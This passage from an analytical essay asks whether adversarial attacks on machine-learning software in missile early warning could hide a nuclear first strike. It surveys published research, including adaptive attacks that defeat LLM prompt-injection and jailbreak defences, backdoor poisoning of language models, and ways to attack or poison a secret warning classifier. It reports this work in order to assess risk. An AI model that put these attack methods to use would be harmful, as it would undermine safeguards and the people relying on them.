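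The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The two being compared always disagreed, so only one could match a person's choice, and the average had to be about 50 per cent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

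### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, provides a proof, but only for changes to the input up to a certain size.

The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the classifier gives the same answer to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change to the input smaller than

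R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a round cloud centred on the original input. A border separates the inputs that the classifier labels "launch" from those it labels "no launch", and 99 per cent of the cloud lies on the "launch" side. For a given p, a flat border is the easiest to cross, because pushing the cloud straight towards it moves copies across as quickly as possible. If 99 per cent of the cloud is on one side of a flat border, the cloud's centre is 2.33 standard deviations (2.33σ) from that border. The attacker has to push the centre across the border to change the majority answer, so the change to the input must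 be at least 2.33σ.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. In a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1, which falls within the guarantee, but turning two black pixels white is a change of about 1.41, which doesn't. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value moves by only 0.003, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

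A larger σ extends the guarantee but adds more noise to the image, which makes the classifier less accurate. Making the classifier more consistent helps only a little. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the radius from 1.16 to 1.55. In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and every reading takes many runs of the classifier.

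Even a perfect certificate would show only that small changes to the input don't change the answer. If a smoothed classifier wrongly labeled a launch "no launch", the defender could certify that answer as easily as a correct one. The certificate also doesn't cover large changes to the scene, such as a missile that looks unlike anything in the training data. Nor does it rule out errors an attacker planted by poisoning that data, or stop an intruder from altering the display.

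### Defences that fail under adaptive attack

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it with weak attacks. Anish Athalye, one of the researchers behind the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, studied this problem with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many attacks follow the gradient, so they fail against a defence that makes the gradient useless, perhaps by adding random steps to the calculation. This effect, called gradient masking, leaves the model's weak spots in place, and an attacker may be able to find them by averaging out the randomness or by preparing the attack on a similar model. *MUTEN* (2021) reports that seven of nine papers on defences at the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking.

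Sometimes a defence's published results show that its evaluation was flawed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence whose designers reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could be that accurate. The error appeared to come from a numerically unstable calculation that interfered with the gradient.

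Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers had already shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and that breaking a single defence usually no longer counts as a research contribution. They also tested whether AI agents could break defences. One agent broke 75 per cent of a set of simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13 per cent of those in real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21 per cent. Those agents date from early 2025, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

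Newer image defences have also been broken. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a method that combines a model's internal readings of an image at several noisy resolutions. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. Because of a bug, an earlier version of the study had used changes ten times larger than the defence allowed, but the corrected attack still broke the defence.

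In the largest recent test, described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models. Most of these defences had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

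One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted part of a prompt with special symbols. A standard set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. PIGuard, a separate model that screens text for attacks, failed against the adaptive attack 71 per cent of the time. MELON runs the system a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one who knew how it worked, 95 per cent.

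Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and feedback because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In a selected group of test cases, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases. A state would therefore be mistaken to trust a defence just because it had stopped every attack the state's own testers tried.

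### Superhuman Go programs

Geist and Lohn thought that if an AI could play parts of a war game better than people, military commanders would probably treat its suggestions as at least as good as those of human advisers. They pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. They warned that such trust might be unjustified, and Go has since provided a good example.

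Go players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it lost to amateur human players. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring, which KataGo had misjudged. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

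Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already made the first by adding examples of the trap to the program's training games. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took only 8 per cent of the computing spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games.

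For the second repair, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 90 per cent of games. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. The new program lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained attacker.

The repairs did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, the final attacker's win rate fell to 42 per cent when the defender searched much more deeply before each move. A newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the same defender at a shallow search, but only 4 per cent at a deeper one. Training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively few resources, but slightly different versions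 of the trap kept working, even though people could handle them easily.

These attackers had a great advantage because they could test any position on the defender's network and practise against it as often as they liked. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of its games against the vision-transformer program, which it had never practised against. A state without a copy of its rival's warning software would be at a similar disadvantage, although the experts beat several programs with one trick, which shows that many systems can share a flaw.

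### Why the weakness has lasted

Part of the explanation is that a model can combine thousands of faint clues, each of which is easy to disturb. For example, a detector might take 10,000 measurements, each averaging 0.03 during a launch and −0.03 otherwise, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the detector can tell whether there is a launch about 99.9 per cent of the time.

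Now suppose an attacker lowers every measurement by 0.06 during a launch. The change is tiny compared with the noise in each measurement, but it moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The detector then misses about 99.9 per cent of launches.

The designers could instead use one strong clue that is right 95 per cent of the time and that small changes can't disguise. That detector would resist the attack, but on an ordinary day it would make about 5 errors in every 100 readings, while the detector that uses faint clues would make about one in 700. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours the faint clues. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), which similarly concludes that robustness inherently involves some loss of accuracy.

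This can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well and resisting attack, since a perfect player would do both. They suspect the weakness comes from how Go programs learn. A program that practises only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent who sets the trap.

The attacker also has the advantage of acting second, and can study the chosen defence and look for a way around it. Secrecy reduces this advantage in nuclear warning. A state can update its software without telling anyone, so a rival that has planned an attack around one version may face another.

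### Why the weakness might fade

Missile detection is a much narrower task than answering questions in a chat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why this helps the defender. With a classifier, a wrong answer is clearly defined, and researchers can limit how far an attacker may change the input and have a computer search for the worst case within that limit. With a language model, people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, an attacker can write almost anything, and human attackers still outperform automated searches. A sensor classifier may therefore be easier to protect than the failures found by Nasr and colleagues suggest. Yet Rando and colleagues call even resistance to small changes in images "largely unsolved".

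Newer defences still bring improvements. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to image classifiers that raised one model's accuracy under attack by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports larger gains from training a language model against an attacking model. Three established attack methods succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model and 7 to 25 per cent of the time after training. Those methods adjust to a model's responses, but nobody designed them to beat this defence. Nasr and colleagues would not call either defence robust until it had withstood an attack designed to beat it.

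Several safeguards can work better than one if they fail for different reasons. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of beating each of three independent checks, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of beating all three. If the checks share a flaw, the chance could stay at 50 per cent. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors and language models, all of them neural networks with similar weaknesses. They still recommended using detectors to stop less sophisticated attackers.

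### What officials and researchers expect

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated guide to attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the guide describes significant problems with existing defences and calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an "open research problem". Vassilev, its lead author, said in a presentation that organisations cannot maximise both and have to decide which matters more for each use.

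In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers may never fully stop prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and the data it reads. David C advises developers to use ordinary software rules to limit what the system can do, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is still too high.

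This warning would apply to a language model that summarised intelligence reports for commanders, if an adversary could get text into those reports. It doesn't apply to an infrared image classifier, because such a classifier doesn't take instructions.

Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress on securing language models. They are less pessimistic about classifiers, where researchers can at least measure whether a defence has improved. The best guide to a missile-warning classifier is therefore the record of attacks on photograph classifiers. Attackers who can adjust every pixel still make the best models misclassify at least a fifth of the photographs they would otherwise get right.

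## Where does nuclear early warning use machine learning, and why?

The third step in the argument is that some country relies on machine-learning software to recognise missiles. Attacks on photograph classifiers matter to a first strike only if this is true. In 2018 Geist and Lohn could only infer that a country would do so. Since then the US Space Force has paid for machine-learning software to sort data from its missile-warning satellites, and one of its contractors says such software is already in use. Crews still assess the results before they pass on a warning.

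### From launch to leader

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engines, which burn for only the first few minutes of its flight. The table is based on *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which describes what would happen if Russia fired a missile at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several warning centres at once |
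| 4 | Warning teams have to report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4–9 | If their confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
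| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president's order passes to the missile crews, who check that it is genuine |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The radars are meant to provide dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two physically different kinds of sensor. A satellite measures heat and a radar measures reflected radio waves, so something that confuses one is unlikely to confuse the other. But the radars can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams give their first report at least six minutes before radar can confirm it, and the president may already have heard the options for retaliation by then. Until radar can confirm the attack, the evidence for it comes from the infrared data and the software that processed it.

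*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the rules that Strategic Command issued for this work in 2011, which may since have been replaced. The rules divide warning into three jobs. Detection is picking out a launch from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination is working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification is passing the result to command centres. In each job, operators can balance performance against the number of false reports, but according to the rules, the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

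The military balances speed against false reports differently for different threats. Missiles aimed at troops abroad may arrive within a few minutes, so regional commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". But as Hayes points out, the same satellites and ground stations serve both purposes, so a flaw in the shared equipment or data could affect both.

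Crew members described the human part of the work in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, an account of the night in April 2024 when Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. A tone alerts the operators that something looks like a missile. One checks its trajectory and profile, and a second experienced operator verifies the result. The crew, usually about half a dozen people, then notifies an operations centre, which warns anyone in the missile's path.

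A computer has therefore already picked out the track before anyone looks at it, though not necessarily by using machine learning. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain that militaries have used rule-based software in nuclear operations for decades. Such software has no training data to poison, but it often performs poorly in situations its programmers didn't foresee. Horowitz and his colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use learned systems in nuclear operations, because adversaries could fool or poison such systems.

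### False Track Reduction

Three years later, a missile-warning project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning won an innovation contest at Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its equipment. A false track is a sensor track that looks like a missile but isn't one. According to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), the software compares dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false in real time. Northrop Grumman developed it for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American constellation of missile-warning satellites.

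Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out at

6,500 ÷ 1,201 ≈ 5.4

real events a month and nearly 6,500 false ones. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut the false ones by 80 per cent and did not discard any real event. The same cut in operations would leave about 1,300 false tracks a month, or 240 for each real event. Instead of about nine tracks an hour, a crew would have fewer than two.

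Other official figures are hard to reconcile with five real events a month. That rate would give about 130 in two years, but in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, Grim quotes a Space Force general who said in July 2025 that crews had tracked thousands of missile launches in the previous two years. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could explain part of the gap, since Sodders was describing conditions in 2023 or earlier. The figures may also measure different things. A crew could record several missiles as one event, or the ratio could cover only one stage of the processing.

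### How much the trial proves

The strength of the evidence from a trial with no misses depends on how many real events the trial contained. Sodders gives only the total number of tracks. If the trial had the same proportion of real events as operations, 100,000 tracks would include about 83 real events.

Let m be the chance that the software discards a real event. If the events are independent, the chance that it discards none of the 83 is

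(1 − m)⁸³

Software that discarded one launch in a hundred would still have a 43 per cent chance of a perfect score. That chance falls to 5 per cent when the miss rate is about 3.5 per cent, so a perfect score would rule out only miss rates higher than that at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the software discards fewer than one launch in a thousand, the developers would need about 3,000 real events without a miss.

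They may have included far more than 83 real launches, since these are the valuable part of such a data set and a sensible tester would add as many as possible. With 1,000 real launches, the limit would fall to 0.3 per cent. But several missiles of one type fired from one place on the same day provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

From a larger sample, the Space Force would still learn only about launches like those in the sample, and no sample can include a real nuclear attack on the United States. Sodders also does not mention any attempt to fool the software, so a perfect score on ordinary tracks provides little evidence of how the software would handle a launch that a rival had designed to look false.

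### What happens to a rejected track

Officials and the developer have given different accounts of what the software does with a track it considers false. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators". Anita McCorvey, the official whose team proposed the project, wanted operators to have as little as possible to read and evaluate, so that they would only have to make the final decision. This suggests that the software removes most false tracks before anyone sees them.

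John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as doubtful but still present it to the operator, who would decide. He said he had never heard of replacing the operator. His account and McCorvey's could both be true if the software moved doubtful tracks to a separate list, but neither of them described this.

If the software removes tracks, a launch that it misjudges disappears from the crew's screens, at least until radar or another satellite detects it. If it only marks them, an operator has a chance, though possibly a small one, to catch the mistake. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of real events. Sodders's figures imply that it would mark about 5,200 tracks a month as false, and that only one in 96,000 of those would be a real launch. About eighteen months would pass, on average, between such mistakes,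 so operators might well stop checking.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) reported that it was due to start operational use in the SBIRS ground stations that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced that this happened. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described it only as software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024. The Space Force may have put it into service quietly, delayed it or dropped it in favour of a newer ground system.

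### The new ground system

That newer system is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE, which is taking over processing data from the warning satellites. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's new processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), said that the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack" and was making the system far more sensitive, so that crews could detect stealthier threats sooner and track them longer.

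This is the most direct public evidence that American missile warning uses machine learning, but it comes from a company promoting its product. SciTec did not explain which tasks the machine-learning components perform or whether any of them can reject a track. The announcements from Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command describe faster and more accurate processing but do not mention AI.

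The delivery also did not cover the whole warning mission. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE went first to a centre that follows regional missile events and gathers technical intelligence. Officials expected it to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027, and they call that squadron's round-the-clock work a "no-fail mission". The programme has run late before. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that government auditors warned in 2023 that key parts might not be ready until after 2025, and that the Space Force arranged an interim ground system for its next generation of satellites. According to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), officials did not expect the part that controls the satellites to be fully working until 2028.

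The Space Force wants new software mainly because it will soon have much more data. For decades it relied mostly on a few large satellites in high orbits for missile warning. The oldest design, the Defense Support Program, first flew in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. Their successors will include many satellites in lower orbits, which can follow a missile after its engines stop. The Pentagon also wants to track hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and are harder to follow. Lt. Col. Dan Groller, who manages FORGE, said the older ground system could not process all this data by itself.

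Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks because they pick up more faint things that are not missiles. If crews stay the same size, software has to reject a growing share of what the satellites detect.

### Combining satellites, radar and intelligence

Less is public about machine learning in the radar step. A summary in Inknowvation, a database of government research awards, describes prototype algorithms that a contractor called TSC built to deal with harmless objects that missile-defence radars pick up. The US Missile Defense Agency cleared the summary for release in December 2020. TSC had tested the idea on a substitute problem and planned to move on to measured radar data, but the summary does not indicate that the algorithms entered service.

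Officials also say in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will eventually take in data from the early-warning radars, so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar track. Matching them sooner would help crews reach a firm assessment. But using one learned model to interpret both sets of data could weaken dual phenomenology, because a single error in the model could affect two checks that should be separate.

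In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, requested a more ambitious system. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for AI that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Each alert must include a confidence score and be able to support an analyst who makes the decisions, a person who supervises, or "automated workflows". The system must also send data directly to other machines to drive automated command and control.

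Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. DIU's request does not mention nuclear warning, but Agahi treats the project as an example of how AI might help with it. Bids were due on 24 September, so the system is in its early stages at most. DIU's requirements cover data protection, access controls and known software flaws, but not testing the AI against inputs designed to fool it. DIU also asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help an analyst investigate a suspicious alert.

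### Russia, China and the limits of public knowledge

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. He thought it "all but certain" that states would use AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors, and that leaders might not realise how far it had shaped what they were told. His article appeared in the same month that the Space Force accepted FORGE's processing software. His statement that there was no evidence is compatible with that acceptance only if the software counts as a neighbouring system, but Hayes treats missile warning as part of nuclear command and control.

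Shanahan's statement also covers Russia and China, but it is about intentions and gives no details of either country's warning software. Neither government appears to have published anything like the American figures on false tracks. In November 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people, not AI, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but this does not prevent either country from using machine learning in early warning.

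Almost everything known about machine learning in early warning concerns the United States. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the third link, especially for Russia, which Geist and Lohn saw moving towards launch on warning. An analyst can reasonably guess that Russia and China face similarly large volumes of data and will be drawn to similar tools, but that is an inference, like the one Geist and Lohn made in 2018.

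### The case that machine learning makes warning more reliable

One argument for using machine learning is that warning teams have little time. On Blair's timeline, a team has about three minutes between the first detection and its first report. If better software produced a clear track 30 seconds sooner, the team would have a sixth more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can process information quickly, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

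This argument is stronger when many missiles are in the air at once. When Iran attacked Israel again in October 2024, it fired about 200 ballistic missiles from several places, and a major quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* called data "a choke point" in passing on the warnings. Crews had trained on data from the April attack, shortened their reports and received better display software. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that one team cut its processing time by more than 38 per cent. Much of that gain came from training and simpler procedures, so AI is not the only way to save time. But there is a limit to how fast people can work, and a large nuclear attack would give them far more to track.

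Better software could also address the fear of a hidden strike by reducing missed launches. A detector with a low alarm threshold catches faint launches but also raises many false alarms from sunlight and hot cloud, and raising the threshold to avoid those false alarms makes it miss more faint launches. A model that better separates missiles from background can reduce both kinds of error.

Suppose a detector gives every event a score. Background events average 0 and faint launches average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds above 3. The detector raises a false alarm for 0.13 per cent of background events and misses 16 per cent of faint launches. Suppose a better model then raises the average score of faint launches to 5 without changing the background scores. If the threshold stays at 3, the false alarm rate stays the same, but the detector misses only 2.3 per cent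 of faint launches. Alternatively, the designers could raise the threshold to 4, which would keep the miss rate at 16 per cent and cut false alarms to about one-fortieth.

According to Agahi, software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice when a sensor's readings follow an unusual pattern that suggests a fault. Detecting faults could be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Shanahan worries about AI's hidden influence on leaders, but he also lists better early warning among AI's possible stabilising effects. He thinks the dangers of AI in nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, mainly because AI might rush those decisions or push people out of them. A tool that sorts tracks for a crew would not necessarily do either.

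Learned software should be compared with the system it would replace, which also misses things. The older system's hand-written rules have blind spots that a rival could study, and a tired operator facing 1,200 false tracks for each real one will make mistakes. A state that refused to use machine learning might be easier to surprise than one that used it carefully. A more sensitive detector would also give an attacker less reason to expect a faint launch to go unnoticed.

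These arguments are strongest for ordinary errors, which engineers can count and reduce. The published trial of False Track Reduction measured average performance, but a deliberate attacker could choose the few launch patterns that the software handles worst.

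## Could an attacker hide a real missile attack from early warning?

Researchers have fooled machine learning systems with altered digits, photographs, road signs and a 3D-printed turtle. A state planning a first strike would have to fool software that detects rocket exhaust in satellite data, and also get past the radars and the crews. This would be hard with one missile, and much harder with hundreds, if the attacker could change only the launch. Tampering with the warning software beforehand would improve the attacker's chances, but the attacker could not be sure the tampering still worked until the missiles were in the air.

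### What an attacker can change about a launch

An intercontinental warhead travels at about 7 kilometres a second, so each kilogram of it carries roughly six times the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases. The missile's engines have to supply this energy within a few minutes, which inevitably produces a large plume of hot gas that the infrared satellites detect.

A plume is also a poor surface for an adversarial pattern. Athalye and his colleagues could choose the colour of every part of their turtle, and the researchers who fooled thermal cameras carefully chose the shapes of their patches. But a plume is moving gas, and from orbit it probably fills only a few pixels, which leaves little room for fine detail.

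The attacker can still choose when and where to launch and, within limits, what path the missiles take. Geist and Lohn imagined an attacker using choices like these to create a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI would classify as safe. But the missiles have to reach their targets, which rules out most paths that would look harmless.

Hypersonic weapons are harder to track than ballistic missiles, with or without AI, and Sodders writes that they also look dimmer on radar. But as more satellites enter service in lower orbits, an attacker will also have to hide such a weapon after its boost phase.

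### Why fewer inputs help the defender

False Track Reduction uses a few dozen features of each track as input, instead of the thousands of pixels in an image. In the linear model described earlier, small changes to a few dozen inputs barely changed the score. To change the score by 2 in a model with 36 features, an attacker would have to change every feature by 0.33, a third of its range if each feature runs from 0 to 1.

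The features also depend on one another. A missile that climbs more slowly is lower at any given moment, so an attacker can't adjust speed and altitude separately the way Goodfellow and his colleagues adjusted individual pixels.

This protection has gaps. Researchers usually limit an attack to small changes so that a person won't notice them, but a missile's owner can accept any change that still lets it reach its target. If a classifier relies mostly on two or three features, an attacker could also ignore the others. The classifier also depends on other software to turn satellite images into tracks. In a statement carried by SpaceWar, SciTec listed image processing, signal detection and machine learning among its improvements to FORGE. If a model at that stage missed a launch, the classifier would have no track to judge.

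Learned filters sometimes discard real objects even when nobody is attacking the filters. *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a filter for a telescope survey that looks for dangerous asteroids. The filter removed about 90 per cent of the false tracks that people had to review each night, but it also lost 0.4 per cent of the real objects. *Small Aerial Target Detection for Airborne Infrared Detection Systems using LightGBM* (2024) reports a similar loss in software that finds aircraft in infrared video. The software kept only detections that formed smooth, continuous paths, which removed most of the false ones but also some real aircraft.

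Random errors of this size could not hide an attack. If a missile filter lost 0.4 per cent of real launches at random, the chance of it losing ten in a row would be about one in a trillion trillion. An attacker needs a flaw that it can trigger on purpose. The asteroid survey's filter did poorly on types of image that were missing from its training data, so an attacker might look for the same weakness in a missile filter.

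### Attacking a secret model

No rival should have a copy of the American warning software, but an attacker can sometimes develop an attack using a substitute model, as Papernot and his colleagues did. A country with its own warning satellites has recordings of its own launches and could train a substitute on them. Both countries' satellites measure heat and movement, so the two models might share some blind spots.

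Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, list other ways to study a secret system. A state could steal the source code, or obtain the finished program and reverse-engineer it. It could also build a replica from what it learns about the hardware and software its rival buys. If it can only send inputs and read outputs, it can try huge numbers of inputs until one makes the system fail.

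It would be hard to test inputs on a missile-warning system. A state can send an input by launching a test missile, but it can't tell from outside whether the rival's crew received a clear alert or the software rejected the track. Papernot's team, by contrast, saw a label for every image it sent.

Some transfer attacks need no feedback from the target, but even the one by Jia and colleagues failed about a third of the time against the newest models. If an attack on warning software did as well, the attacker would face about a one in three chance of discovery, and nuclear retaliation would probably follow. The researchers could also measure their success rate through repeated attempts, while a state planning a surprise attack would have to estimate it from tests on its own substitute for the warning software.

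Secret updates add to the uncertainty, since an attacker might never learn that the version it had prepared for had been replaced. Groller, who manages FORGE, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done" with it, because it has to take in data from each new sensor.

### Shaping what the software learns

An attacker may be able to influence the model through its training data. The developers of False Track Reduction planned algorithms "informed by operational data logs", according to Sodders. Those logs presumably include other countries' test launches, so a country that tests missiles has some control over what the software learns about them.

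The false precedents that Geist and Lohn described would work badly here because every test launch is a real missile event, and radar and later intelligence would usually confirm it. Each test would therefore give the developers another correctly labelled example of the kind of launch the attacker wants to hide.

The attacker could instead avoid testing a certain kind of flight where the satellites could detect it. The software would then have no examples to learn from, and might handle such a flight as badly as the asteroid filter handled unfamiliar images. But the software might classify the launch as an unusual missile rather than a false alarm, and crews would probably examine it closely. The attacker would also be risking its survival on a kind of flight it had never tried.

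The number of poisoned examples needed is another obstacle. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. A country that fired ten test missiles a year would take 25 years to supply as many examples. A small classifier might need far fewer, but a rival can feed data only slowly to a system that learns from missile launches.

### Hiding a whole salvo

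An attack meant to destroy another country's nuclear forces would involve many missiles, perhaps hundreds. Suppose each one evades detection with probability p, and what happens to one has no effect on the others. The chance that all n of them evade detection is

pⁿ

The table gives this chance for a few invented values.

| Chance that each missile evades detection | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
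|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A trick that hides a single missile 99 times in 100 would be remarkable by the standards of published attacks on physical objects, yet it would hide every missile in a salvo of 300 only about one time in 20. To have a 90 per cent chance of hiding all 300, an attacker would have to reduce each missile's chance of being seen to about one in 2,850.

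The attacker might not need to hide every missile. If each of 300 missiles had a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, the defender would detect three on average and would have a 42 per cent chance of detecting no more than two. Leaders who saw only two missiles might suspect an accident or a sensor fault and hesitate to order a massive response. But the American procedure that Blair describes begins when crews report a single threatening missile, so even one detection would alert the president's advisers.

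The larger problem with the calculation is that it assumes the missiles evade detection independently. That assumption would be reasonable if the misses came from random noise in each track. But an adversarial attack exploits a particular flaw in the software, and the same software evaluates every track. If 300 similar missiles all have the feature that triggers the flaw, they may all go undetected.

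Suppose the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of being right about the flaw. If it is right, each missile evades detection with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and if it is wrong, the defender detects them all. The chance of hiding all 300 is

0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A single missile in this example has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with 99 per cent in the earlier one. Yet the whole salvo's chance is 87 per cent, up from 5 per cent. When the same flaw applies to every missile, a larger salvo is barely easier for the defender to detect.

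Real salvos fall between these two cases. The missiles would launch from different places, in different weather, and several satellites would observe them from different angles. They might also be of several types, and a flaw that hides one type might not hide another. The software would classify each missile repeatedly while its engines burned, so the attacker would face the same difficulty as someone trying to hide a road sign from a car that stores each detection.

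Dependence between missiles can also favour the defender. A crew that sees one missile is likely to look again at tracks the software has rejected, so the first detection makes others more likely. An unusual number of rejections could also reveal the attack. On Sodders's figures, False Track Reduction would reject about seven tracks an hour in normal use. If it rejected 300 within ten minutes, a counter with no machine learning could raise an alarm. The counter would not help if the flaw were in the earlier software that creates the tracks, because there would be no rejections to count.

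### Radar and the risk of a shared failure

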